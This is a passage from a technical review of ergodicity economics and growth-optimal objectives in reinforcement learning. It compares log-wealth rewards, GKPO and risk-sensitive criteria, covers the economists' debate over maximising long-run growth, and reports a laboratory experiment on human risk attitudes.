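| 4 | +1.66 | +2.06 | +2.19 |

Under expected wealth, the attempt that gained 10% has a negative advantage because one lucky attempt raised the mean. GKPO gives it a positive advantage and penalises the near-total loss much more heavily. On actual training runs, GKPO's advantages had a rank correlation of 0.96 with those of the Kelly objective, compared with 0.82 for GRPO's.

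The bound can reduce growth. With large groups, GKPO maximises the expected value of $X^{\beta}$, much as a very patient agent with a signed root would at $N \approx 4$. In the coin toss, its best stake would be about 0.34, at which wealth grows by 0.55% per toss instead of the maximum of 0.62%. Unlike the signed root, GKPO requires non-negative wealth, so it doesn't apply directly to tasks with arbitrary positive and negative scores.

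### What each method requires

| Method | Information it needs | Extra settings | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned transformation | A recorded trajectory of returns | Smoothing, and how often to re-estimate | Coin toss, cart-pole, reacher |
| Signed root | The rewards in each window | $\lambda$, $N$, overlapping windows or not | Coin toss, Lunar Lander, cart-pole |
| Longer episodes | Repeated rounds in which wealth compounds | Rounds per episode | Coin toss, safe or risky multiplier, investment |
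| GKPO | Final wealth in a group of attempts | $\beta$, group size, overall scale of the advantages | Long-horizon environments such as trading |

The learned transformation describes the dynamics most specifically, and a designer can inspect the function. The signed root can update during an episode, but Baumann and colleagues note that it currently works only with a finite set of actions. Longer episodes need the least new code, but the environment must let the agent face the same choice many times. Baumann and colleagues also expect that learning how states change over time will be hard in complex environments. In a version of the task with a separate state for every time step, agents took longer to reach the growth-optimal policy and had to learn from whole trajectories.

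Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the first three methods have been tested only in relatively simple environments. The tasks that compound have one or two possible outcomes per action and fixed probabilities, while cart-pole has no compounding. *KellyBench* (2026) offers a harder test, in which an agent manages a betting bankroll over a season of matches. The reward after each matchday is the change in log wealth, so the total equals the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. To test the signed root or longer episodes there, a researcher could train agents on plain changes in the bankroll and use the log-wealth reward only to score them.

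## Comparison with risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also replaces the plain expected return, but it does so to make outcomes vary less or worst cases less bad, even if that lowers the average return. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) motivates the approach with an ordinary agent trained to balance a pole of length 0.5, whose performance dropped sharply at other lengths between 0.2 and 0.8. Cart-pole rewards don't compound, so this weakness has nothing to do with a gap between the mean and the typical trajectory.

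### Three ways to penalise risk

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain return of 5 and a gamble that returns 12 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has a mean of 6 and a variance of 36. Risk-sensitive methods score it in several ways:

- A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean: $\mathbb{E}[R] - c\,\mathrm{Var}[R]$.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The designer sets this share, $\tau$.
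- The *exponential criterion* is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$. It is risk-averse if $\beta$ is negative and risk-seeking if $\beta$ is positive. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the noise constant in the earlier derivation of transformations.)

| Criterion | Score of the gamble | Score of the certain return | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6 | 5 | gamble |
| Variance penalty, $c = 0.05$ | 4.2 | 5 | certain return |
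| CVaR, $\tau = 0.75$ | 4 | 5 | certain return |
| Exponential, $\beta = -0.1$ | 4.3 | 5 | certain return |
| Exponential, $\beta = 0.1$ | 7.7 | 5 | gamble |

With milder settings, such as $c = 0.02$, $\tau = 0.9$ or $\beta = -0.05$, the agent would take the gamble after all.

The exponential criterion is close to a variance penalty when $\beta$ is small, because

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R].$$

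Noorani and colleagues also use a second interpretation of the criterion, which explains why it can make agents robust. For negative $\beta$, the criterion equals a worst-case expected return plus a penalty. An imaginary opponent changes the probabilities of the trajectories to make this total as small as possible, and the penalty rises with the size of the change. In the gamble with $\beta = -0.1$, the opponent's best move is to cut the chance of winning from 50% to 23%. This lowers the mean to 2.8 and adds a penalty of 1.5, which gives the 4.3 in the table. An agent that does well against such an opponent has some protection if the environment differs from the one it trained in.

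### When an exponential transformation makes growth steady

In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues ask for which environments the exponential function would be an ergodicity transformation. They use

$$h(R) = \beta e^{\beta R},$$

which increases with $R$ for either sign of $\beta$. As in the earlier derivation, the transformed return should follow a Brownian motion with a constant drift $\mu$ and constant noise $\sigma$. The noise of the original return must then be $\sigma/h'(R)$, and Itô's lemma gives the drift that goes with it:

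$$dR = \left(\frac{\mu}{\beta^2}e^{-\beta R} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^3}e^{-2\beta R}\right)dt + \frac{\sigma}{\beta^2}e^{-\beta R}\,dW .$$

There is a shortcut to the solution. If $h$ follows a Brownian motion with drift, then

$$\beta e^{\beta R(t)} = \beta e^{\beta R(0)} + \mu t + \sigma W(t),$$

and solving for the return gives

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(e^{\beta R(0)} + \frac{\mu t + \sigma W(t)}{\beta}\right).$$

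For positive $\beta$ and $\mu$, the term $\mu t$ eventually dominates, so the return grows like the logarithm of time. With $\beta = \mu = 1$, a starting return of 0 and no noise, the return reaches 2.4 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Both the drift and the noise shrink exponentially as the return rises, whereas gains and losses in the coin toss compound, growing in proportion to wealth.

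In the risk-averse case, $\beta$ is negative and $h$ can never rise above zero, so $h$ can't grow steadily forever. With $\beta = -1$, $\mu = 0.1$, a starting return of 0 and no noise, the solution is $R(t) = -\ln(1 - 0.1t)$, which becomes infinite at step 10. Baumann and colleagues write their solution with absolute values inside the logarithm, which hides this. A return that fits the risk-averse version exactly and keeps rising would have to become infinite in finite time, although they conclude that this version suits environments with a positive drift.

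A negative $\beta$ does fit returns that fall like the logarithm of time. Their robot arm, whose reward is the negative distance to a target, can produce such returns if it approaches the target ever more slowly. For example, if the distance after $t$ steps is $1/(1+t)$, the return is roughly $-\ln(1+t)$, and $\beta = -1$ transforms it into a quantity that falls by 1 per step.

### The exponential criterion in the coin toss

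Baumann and colleagues then trained PPO on the coin toss with exponentially transformed returns, using various values of $\beta$. The agents consistently learned to bet nothing when $\beta$ was negative. With positive values, training soon ran into numerical problems, because wealth can already grow exponentially and the transformation exponentiates it again. With $\beta = 1$, for example, five heads in a row at full stake raise wealth from 100 to 759, and $e^{759}$ is too large for double-precision arithmetic.

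They consider both results unsurprising, since the transformation suits logarithmic growth and the coin toss compounds. That explains why the exponential is the wrong scale, but not why the agents bet nothing at all. The bet is favourable, so some small stake always improves the risk-averse criterion. Setting the derivative for one toss to zero gives the best stake in money:

$$\frac{\ln 1.25}{0.9\,|\beta|} \approx \frac{0.248}{|\beta|}.$$

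This stake doesn't depend on wealth, because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the exponential criterion. For a player with 100, it is 0.25% of wealth at $\beta = -1$, 2.5% at $\beta = -0.1$ and 24.8% at $\beta = -0.01$, which is almost exactly the Kelly fraction. But a player with $\beta = -0.01$ still stakes 24.8 after becoming a millionaire. Their wealth grows by about 1.24 per toss on average, or 1,240 in 1,000 tosses, while the median Kelly player who starts with 100 reaches 49,800. To match Kelly betting, the designer would have to shrink $\beta$ towards zero in inverse proportion to wealth, which amounts to using a logarithm.

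A stake of zero is therefore close to optimal only for strongly negative $\beta$. Otherwise it suggests that training failed, and vanishing rewards are a likely cause. At $\beta = -1$ and a wealth of 100, the transformed return is about $-4\times10^{-44}$, which gives an algorithm almost no learning signal.

The numerical problems are partly a matter of implementation. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) reports the same pattern in cart-pole. An agent that estimated exponentials directly had values and gradients near zero for negative $\beta$ and enormous ones for positive $\beta$, and it learned an optimal policy for only one of four settings of $\beta$ between −1 and 1. When the network estimated the logarithm of the exponential instead, with rescaled and clipped updates, the agent learned an optimal policy for all four. The same changes might stop the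 overflow in the coin toss, but they wouldn't help the risk-seeking agent. With a positive $\beta$, the criterion rewards variability as well as the favourable odds, so its optimum is to stake everything on every toss.

### A preference or a property of the environment

A risk parameter expresses a preference, so two designers can choose $\beta = -0.1$ and $\beta = -0.01$ for the same environment and both be right about what they want. An ergodicity transformation is determined by the environment's dynamics. In the coin toss, only the logarithm, up to scale and an additive constant, gives steady growth, so a designer who wants steady growth and picks the square root has made a mistake about the game. Verbruggen and colleagues similarly contrast the personal preferences behind utility functions with the objective structure of the dynamics.

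With compounding, the growth rate of a single trajectory is approximately the mean percentage gain per step minus half its variance. A variance-penalised objective can therefore approximate growth, as Verbruggen and colleagues note, but only if the coefficient on the variance is one half. In the coin toss, this coefficient gives a best stake of 0.247. A coefficient of 1 gives 0.123, and a coefficient of one quarter gives 0.494, at which wealth hardly grows. A designer who dislikes fluctuations may still prefer 0.123, but for a reason other than growth.

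The ergodicity and risk-sensitive approaches differ in how a designer arrives at the function, but they can lead to the same training. In the coin toss, training on changes in log wealth is identical to maximising $\mathbb{E}[\ln R(T)]$, the expected *logarithmic utility* of final wealth, so the agent's rewards and behaviour would be the same whichever argument its designer had in mind.

The two designers would choose different transformations if the game changed. Suppose the player wins 50 or loses 40 on each toss, regardless of wealth, and can borrow. Growth is now additive, so the ergodicity transformation becomes $R$ itself and the agent accepts the bet at any wealth. A designer whose preference is logarithmic keeps the logarithm, and their agent, if it judges each toss separately, refuses the bet when wealth is below 200. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe risk-sensitive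 and ergodicity transformations as equivalent only for specific reward dynamics.

### Ergodic risk measures

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also uses the word "ergodic" in another sense. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) studies agents that never stop operating and may have to adapt to new conditions, and argues that the usual risk measures don't suit them. A *static* measure scores the return at one fixed time, so it ignores everything later, and moving that time to infinity would require unlimited memory. A *nested* measure builds the risk of a long run from one-step risks, which forces the agent to rank future outcomes consistently over time, even after new information arrives.

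An *ergodic risk measure* drops that requirement. The agent must be able to compute its current risk accurately from a finite stretch of recent experience. The main example averages a one-step risk over time:

$$\bar\rho = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho(r_t),$$

where $\rho(r_t)$ could be the CVaR of the reward at step $t$.

Rojas and Lee tested this with a choice between two states. The red state gives rewards around −0.7. The blue state gives rewards around −1.0 or −0.2 with equal probability, so its mean is higher, at −0.6, but its worst rewards are lower. The mean of the worst tenth of rewards is about −0.79 for red and about −1.07 for blue. The agents began with $\tau = 0.9$, which is nearly risk-neutral, and learned to stay in the blue state. After 50,000 steps, Rojas and Lee lowered $\tau$ to 0.1, and the agents moved to the red state. In another test, $\tau$ stayed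 fixed while the rewards changed twice, and the agents found the state with the better CVaR each time.

Long-run performance on one trajectory would favour blue throughout. Over 1,000 steps, an agent in the blue state collects about −600, give or take 13, and an agent in the red state about −700. Nearly every agent is therefore better off in blue, and the risk-averse agent gives up about 0.1 per step to avoid rewards of −1. This trade-off makes sense only if a single bad step does harm that the rewards don't include. The measure would also miss harm from several bad steps in a row, because it depends on the distribution of single rewards and not on their order.

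Rojas and Lee see a parallel with Peters's work, since both favour objectives with ergodic properties. Peters begins with non-ergodic wealth and looks for a scale on which its growth is ergodic. Rojas and Lee instead assume an environment with finitely many states, bounded rewards and, for example, a single recurrent class under the policy, so that the long-run risk doesn't depend on where the agent started. They then change what the agent values within that environment. Their results don't apply to the coin toss if wealth is part of the state, because the toss then doesn't meet these assumptions.

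### Exact results for multiplicative rewards

Exponential criteria also involve compounding, because they turn a sum of rewards into a product: $e^{\beta(r_1 + r_2)} = e^{\beta r_1}e^{\beta r_2}$. Baier and colleagues give this as one reason to study MDPs with multiplicative rewards. They use a known model to calculate the expected product over an infinite run, taking time to infinity before averaging.

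Their central result is that, for a chain whose states all lead to one another, the expected limiting product is zero if the long-run average of the logarithm of the factors is negative, and the expected limiting product is infinite if that average is positive. Like the average reward along a single trajectory, this rule excludes the ruinous stakes in the coin toss but can't rank those that let wealth grow.

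Baier and colleagues also prove results about the complexity of the calculation. For a Markov chain, every step takes polynomial time except deciding whether one product of large powers exceeds another, and they know of no general polynomial-time method for that comparison. Distinguishing a limit of zero from a limit of infinity is at least as hard. If the process is certain to end in an absorbing state, this difficulty does not arise, and even the best policy in an MDP can be found in polynomial time.

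In the borderline case, the average logarithm is exactly zero. At a stake of 0.5 in the coin toss, for example, heads multiplies wealth by 1.25 and tails by 0.8, which cancel. Wealth then swings forever and passes every level, however high or low. Baier and colleagues show that an agent with the option to leave such a game can make its expected product infinite by waiting for a high enough value and then stopping. This requires unlimited memory, because the agent has to keep track of the product so far. In the coin toss, a player using this strategy would reach any target with probability one, even though wealth has no long-run growth. But the expected wait is infinite even for a gain of 25%, and wealth can fall almost to nothing in the meantime.

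## Should an individual maximise long-run growth?

An agent trained on changes in log wealth behaves the same whether its designer wanted steady growth or simply has logarithmic tastes. The two reasons lead to different advice for people, though. Peters and his colleagues think an individual should maximise long-run growth whatever their attitude to risk, and many economists disagree. The argument for growth runs roughly as follows:

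1. An individual lives through one trajectory.
2. The ensemble average covers trajectories that the individual will never live through, so the individual doesn't receive it.
3. After a long enough time, the option with the highest growth rate is ahead of any other, with a probability as close to one as we like.
4. The individual should therefore choose the option with the highest growth rate.

The claim about ending ahead is a mathematical result that holds under the conditions given earlier for an ergodicity transformation. Concluding that an individual should maximise long-run growth also requires assuming that people ought to prefer whatever will almost surely end ahead. Most of the dispute is about that assumption and whether it matters that nobody receives the ensemble average.

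### Does anyone need to receive the average?

In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Peters and Adamou describe expected utility as an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen. They accept an expected value as a guide in two cases. The first is when people actually pool and share their resources across a large group. The second is when the quantity is ergodic and the individual observes it for long enough that its time average converges.

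Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is only a score for ranking options. Suppose a person values money by its square root and faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. The expected utility is 5, the same as for a certain 25, so the person should swap the gamble for any certain sum above 25. This advice holds even though the gamble never pays 25, and it can apply to one person choosing once, with no averaging over time or people.

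The usual justification for the score is a set of axioms about preferences that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The most debated axiom, *independence*, requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin flip between A and C to one between B and C. Anyone whose preferences satisfy this and a few other conditions ranks gambles as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Peters and Adamou regard these axioms as psychological and offer growth as an alternative foundation based on dynamics. *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) gives axioms for the growth rule, to show economists where it departs from their established models.

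Expected utility theory also does not require maximising expected money. A player with logarithmic utility would stake 25% of their wealth on the coin toss rather than all of it, even if there were only one toss. So although the coin toss is a good argument against maximising expected wealth, it does not count against expected utility theory.

Peters and Adamou make a stronger claim, that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They write that these maximisers are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. The coin toss is a counterexample. A player with the utility function $-1/x$ is more cautious than one with logarithmic utility and stakes about 12.5% of wealth. The player's wealth then grows by 0.47% per toss in the long run, so utility rises over time on almost every trajectory. In this game, wealth shrinks in the long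 run only for players who stake more than half of it. However, any constant stake other than 25% gives slower long-run growth than the maximum.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the growth maximiser almost surely ends ahead, but denied that this makes growth the right goal. He made the objection in 1971 and again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979). He opened the 1979 article by conceding that a player who maximises mean log wealth will, with odds that go to one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But a person can know this, he argued, and still reasonably prefer another strategy, however long the game.

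The coin toss shows how both can be true. For a player who values wealth by its square root and stakes a fraction $F$, each toss multiplies expected utility by

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1+0.5F}+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-0.4F}.$$

Expected utility grows fastest at $F = 0.5$, where it rises by 0.62% per toss, but the long-run growth rate of wealth there is exactly zero. At the Kelly fraction of 0.25, expected utility rises by only 0.47% per toss.

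A Kelly player and a square-root player start with the same wealth and bet on the same tosses. The Kelly player's wealth is multiplied by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails, and the square-root player's by 1.25 on heads and 0.8 on tails. The Kelly player is ahead as long as fewer than 52.8% of the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Chance that the Kelly player is ahead | Expected square root of wealth at $F=0.5$, relative to $F=0.25$ |
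|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 69% | 1.17 times |
| 1,000 | 96% | 4.7 times |
| 10,000 | all but about 1 in 80 million | 5.4 million times |

As the game gets longer, the Kelly player becomes almost certain to win, but the Kelly strategy gets steadily worse by the other player's own standard, so the two criteria still disagree in long games.

As with the growing mean, most of the square-root player's expected utility comes from rare trajectories, in this case those with about five heads in every nine tosses. In 1,000 tosses, the chance of at least 556 heads is roughly 1 in 4,500. A player who got exactly 556 heads would have about 7 trillion after staking half each time, compared with about 13 billion after staking the Kelly fraction.

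Samuelson questioned arguments from near-certainty in an earlier essay, *Risk and Uncertainty*. One of its examples is a series of 100 bets, each risking $100. The chance of losing them all is 1 in $2^{100}$, but the loss would be $10,000. A person living at the edge of subsistence might refuse any series that could end in a loss, even if adding more bets made a loss very unlikely.

### Is the square-root player making a mistake?

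The square-root player can calculate the same probabilities as the Kelly player and know that they will probably end up with less money, so they aren't making a mistake about the game. If square-root utility really describes their preferences, staking half is the best way to satisfy them.

But those preferences are stranger than they look. The table shows wealth after 1,000 tosses, starting from 100. The *certainty equivalent* in the last row is the guaranteed sum that a square-root player would value as much as the whole game.

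| | $F = 0.25$ | $F = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 151 | 0.0009 |
| Median | 49,800 | 100 |
| 95th percentile | 16.5 million | 10.9 million |
| Mean | 25 million | 5.3 trillion |
| Certainty equivalent, square-root utility | 1.1 million | 24.8 million |

A square-root player would turn down a guaranteed 24 million to play this game at $F = 0.5$, despite having only about a 4% chance of ending with more than that and nearly an even chance of ending below the 100 they started with. Few people would make that choice, which suggests that few people value money by its square root from fractions of a cent up to trillions, even if the function describes their attitude to small bets reasonably well.

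The best argument for maximising growth is that the Kelly player does better at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. In a long enough game, the Kelly player does better at any fixed percentile, because their lead in average log wealth grows in proportion to time, while the spread in log wealth grows only with the square root of time. Anyone who judges a strategy by its median, or by how it turns out for all but the luckiest 1% of players, should therefore favour growth in a very long game. Judging strategies this way is sensible, but it is a preference about risk and doesn't follow from the premises about single trajectories.

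Peters and Adamou also make an evolutionary argument that agents that maximise growth accumulate more resources than others in the long run and come to dominate their environment. If this is right, such agents should be common, but it doesn't follow that someone who wants something else should maximise growth.

### What the growth rule leaves out

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset with interest rate $r$ and a risky one with expected return $m$ and volatility $s$, and keeps the proportions fixed. Maximising growth means putting the share $(m-r)/s^2$ into the risky asset. An expected utility maximiser with a *relative risk aversion* of $\eta$, a number that measures dislike of proportional gains and losses, chooses

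$$F^{*}=\frac{m-r}{\eta\,s^{2}}.$$

The answers agree only for $\eta = 1$, or logarithmic utility. With $m = 7\%$, $r = 2\%$ and $s = 20\%$, the growth maximiser invests 125% of their wealth, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with $\eta = 2.5$ invests 50%, which lowers long-run growth from 5.1% to 4% a year and volatility from 25% to 10%. The second investor's caution is an error under the growth rule but a matter of preference in expected utility theory.

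Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics, the name Peters and his colleagues use for their programme, makes too few testable predictions to count as science. This objection is overstated, since Toda describes the investment share above as one such prediction. Peters and Adamou also predict that people's apparent utility functions should change when the dynamics of their wealth change.

Toda's example about spending is harder to answer. An investor earns an income in youth, middle age and retirement, and must decide in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. A student of economics can compute the best plan if given a utility function for spending. Growth maximisation does not account for spending. Taken literally, it would require the investor to spend nothing, since every purchase lowers final wealth. We could fix a spending plan first and then maximise the growth of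 what is left, but choosing the plan requires a judgement about what the money is for. Peters and Adamou list work on discounting, insurance and the timing of choices among the applications of their approach, but they do not list a solution to this problem.

Doctor and colleagues also point out that people want to avoid large temporary falls in income and to spend more while they raise children, so they care about how their wealth changes along the way as well as how fast it grows in the long run. Between 45% and 50% of Kelly players in the coin toss fall to half their starting wealth or less at some point, although almost all of them eventually grow rich. Staking half the Kelly fraction reduces this risk to about 12% and still gives three quarters of the growth, so someone with rent to pay could reasonably accept slower growth in exchange for the lower risk.

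### Does growth replace preferences?

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology, and that growth rules are always incompatible with expected utility theory.

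That last claim is compatible with Peters and Adamou's result that the two theories coincide when the utility function is the ergodicity transformation, because that result holds within one game. The theories differ when the game changes, because a growth maximiser then changes scale and an expected utility maximiser doesn't. Peters and Adamou accept this, writing that the same person will value the same gamble differently if the way it repeats changes, and that this would be irrational under expected utility theory.

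Ford explains in a forum comment why it is awkward to use expected wealth for one-off gambles and growth for repeated ones. Anyone can restate a finite series of bets as one bet. Two coin tosses that each gain 50% or lose 40% of the player's wealth amount to a single bet with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. A player who cares only about wealth at the end has no reason to treat the two descriptions differently. Yet the rule would accept the single bet, which gains 10.25% on average, and refuse the two tosses.

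A defender of growth can answer that the bet isn't a one-off if the player will reinvest the proceeds. That is fair, but an expected utility maximiser can take later investments into account too. Doctor and colleagues insist that expected utility theory applies to final outcomes, so a correct analysis of a repeated game has to cover the whole sequence.

Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, respond to a different part of the criticism. They read Ford and Kay as claiming that the growth rule works only when no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make it trivial. They answer that uncertainty is large where their model operates. They also point to laboratory experiments in which the two theories make different predictions, which the next section discusses.

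As the number of tosses grows, the player's average growth rate becomes more predictable, but their wealth becomes less so. At the Kelly fraction, the average growth rate of log wealth has a mean of 0.0062 per toss, with a standard deviation of 0.0035 after 1,000 tosses and 0.0011 after 10,000. Meanwhile, the 95th percentile of wealth is about 110,000 times the 5th after 1,000 tosses and nearly $10^{16}$ times after 10,000. Uncertainty about wealth matters to people because wealth is what they spend. Hulme and colleagues are right that plenty of uncertainty remains, but that also leaves room for people to differ about how much of it they want.

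Ford and Kay, in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, say that the reply misread them and left their criticism unanswered. They have a point on the normative question, because showing that a model operates under real uncertainty or predicts behaviour well doesn't show that people ought to follow it.

### Short horizons and single choices

Someone who accepts growth as the right goal for an endless game still has to ask how long a finite game must be for that goal to make sense. In the investment example, the growth maximiser has a 34% chance of being behind the cautious investor after 30 years, and the chance of being ahead reaches 95% only after about 480 years.

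Doctor and colleagues construct a more extreme case with a starting wealth of $10,000 and three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B has a 1 in 10,000 chance in each round of dividing wealth by $10^{200{,}000}$, and otherwise multiplies it by ten, so it has a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million. The growth rule still ranks A above B, because wealth falls by an average of 3 powers of ten per round under A and 19 under B.

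This doesn't refute the claim about ending ahead, which concerns the long run. In an endless game, B's disasters would eventually outweigh all its gains. But A becomes more likely than not to be ahead only after about 6,900 rounds, so the growth rate is useless as a guide to playing three rounds. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which favours A even for a single round because the logarithm gives enormous weight to the difference between a tiny fraction of a cent and a far tinier one.

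One-time choices raise a further problem. Suppose someone can toss the coin once at full stake and will then invest for life at a steady 3% a year, whether or not they toss. Compared with refusing, heads leaves them 50% richer at every later date and tails leaves them 40% poorer. The long-run growth rate is 3% whether they refuse, get heads or get tails, because the effect of one toss on log wealth vanishes when divided by an ever longer time. The chance that tossing leaves them richer than refusing stays at 50% forever. Neither option meets Peters and Adamou's criterion, so the criterion doesn't settle whether to toss, even though the toss affects the person's wealth for life.

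The natural response is to treat the toss as one of many risks in a lifetime, whose effects on log wealth add up even if no two are alike. A *policy* of accepting every such toss does have a growth rate, and at full stake it is a bad one. This reasoning works well for small risks that recur in some form, such as investments or insurance contracts. It works less well for buying a house or choosing a career, where one decision may outweigh most of the others and there are too few similar ones for luck to even out.

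Ruin is different because a single loss can end the series, but Ford warns against making it a special case with its own rules. A gambler with an edge who brings limited cash to a casino may run out and have to stop for the night. Running out is an absorbing state for the evening's play, but it hardly requires a different theory than if the casino took credit cards. The importance of ruin depends on how much the gambler loses by having to stop, which in turn depends on what else the gambler can do.

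### When the ensemble average is real

The premise that an individual lives through only one trajectory also has exceptions. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters accepts that an ensemble average is meaningful when many participants play independently and agree to share their payouts. Each member can then receive part of that average as money.

Take two players with 100 each who stake everything on separate coins and share equally after every toss. If one gets heads and the other tails, they have 150 and 60, and each leaves with 105. Together they face multipliers of 1.5, 1.05 and 0.6 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so their long-run growth rate is

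$$\tfrac14\ln 1.5+\tfrac12\ln 1.05+\tfrac14\ln 0.6\approx-0.0019.$$

With three players, the possible multipliers are 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The growth rate becomes positive:

$$\tfrac18\ln 1.5+\tfrac38\ln 1.2+\tfrac38\ln 0.9+\tfrac18\ln 0.6\approx 0.0157.$$

| Players who share after every toss | Long-run change in wealth per toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
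| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 5 | +3.0% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| 100 | +4.9% |

Adding a third player thus turns a losing game into a winning one, although each player's coin stays the same. Ten players get most of the 5% by which the mean grows.

The sharing has to be frequent. If three players keep their own winnings and divide the total only when the game ends, the total eventually shrinks at the same rate as a lone player's wealth. The same is true for any fixed number of players.

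The coins also have to be independent. Suppose that in half of the rounds, chosen at random, every player's money depends on the same toss. Even an infinitely large group then loses 0.2% per round, no better than two players with separate coins, because adding players can't remove a risk that they all share.

Peters and Adamou count cooperation and insurance among the behaviours that their approach explains, because both can raise growth. A player who pools wealth with a partner gives up 45 in a round where the player gets heads and the partner gets tails, but over many rounds pooling leaves both better off. Pooling is also the better choice under expected utility theory, because it keeps each player's expected wealth the same and reduces the spread of outcomes. Any risk-averse player would agree to it before the toss, even for a single round. The advantage of pooling is therefore no evidence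 for one theory over the other, though it does show that the right stake depends on who else shares the result.

### The owner of many agents and the user of one

A policy that makes money for the owner of many agents can lose money for most people who use only one. Suppose a company gives 10,000 trading agents 100 each, and every agent stakes everything on its own coin for ten tosses. The average per agent has an expected value of 163 and a standard deviation of about 2%, so the company will almost certainly make a profit close to 63%. If each agent instead belongs to a different customer, the median customer ends with 59, and 62% of customers lose money.

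Over 100 tosses, owning many agents is no longer enough, because half of the expected value comes from agents with at least 72 heads, and there is only a 6% chance that any of the 10,000 gets that many. The company has to move money between its agents. If it divides the total equally among them after every toss, its million should grow to about 130 million, give or take roughly 4%. The company can then use expected return as its objective, because its own single trajectory stays close to the ensemble average.

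A customer with one agent can't do this and would be better served by a policy trained on log wealth, perhaps with a smaller stake if large temporary losses would hurt. A company that trains its agents on expected return and then sells them one at a time gives each customer a policy that made sense only for the company. Taking a share of the customers' profits could make this worse, because the company would collect from the few who profit without covering anyone's losses.

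Permanent failures divide owners and users in a similar way. A fleet owner who can replace a delivery robot for less than 910 points earns more per trip by using the direct route and treating lost robots as a running cost. Someone who owns one robot and can't afford another has to count the loss of everything it would have earned later. A self-driving car company can't replace a passenger who is killed, however much it spends.

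Even a large fleet of agents may be less diversified than it looks. If all the agents run the same trained model, they may make the same mistake in the same conditions. If 10,000 copies all stake everything on the same market movement, they will all win or all lose together, so moving money between them won't help.

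## Do people's choices follow the growth dynamics?

Whether or not people should maximise long-run growth, researchers can test whether they do. Experimenters usually describe attitudes to risk with the *isoelastic* family of utility functions,

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

which becomes $\ln x$ at $\eta = 1$. Here $\eta$ is relative risk aversion, as in the previous section, and $\eta = 0$ means linear utility. If people maximise growth, the same person should have an $\eta$ of 0 when gains add and 1 when they compound. If people instead apply a fixed utility function to each gamble separately, $\eta$ can differ between people but shouldn't change with the dynamics.

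For example, suppose a player with 1,000 points must choose between two fair coin tosses. The risky one leaves the player with 2,164 or 427 points, and the safer one with 1,446 or 841. If every later round adds or subtracts the same amounts, the risky toss gains an average of 296 points per round and the safer one 144, so a growth maximiser takes the risky one. If later rounds instead multiply wealth by the same factors, the risky toss shrinks wealth by 3.9% per round in the long run and the safer one increases it by 10.3%, so a growth maximiser switches to the safer one. A player with a fixed $\eta$ makes the same choice both times, taking the risky toss if $\eta$ is below about 0.5.

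Most laboratory experiments can't test this, because they offer single gambles and leave open how wealth will develop afterwards.

### Eighteen people in a brain scanner

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested 18 people on two days. Each day, participants started with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched nine abstract images appear 37 times each. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner whenever it appeared. On the other day, each image multiplied the participant's wealth by a fixed factor between roughly a half and two.

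Participants then made 312 choices between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two of the images. They didn't see the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters applied ten randomly chosen results to each participant's wealth and paid out the resulting amount, up to 2,000 kroner.

The most probable value of $\eta$ was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the compounding day. The average increase was 1.00, with a 95% credible interval from 0.83 to 1.17. If the model is right, this interval contains the true value with 95% probability. Every participant's pair of values was closer to the growth prediction than to a constant $\eta$.

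A simpler analysis supports this result only for the compounding day. In 25 of the 312 choices, linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. Participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the compounding day, when it maximises growth, and 49% of the time on the additive day, when the linear option does. The estimate of 0.15 comes from fitting a curve to all 312 choices, most of which don't distinguish between the two functions.

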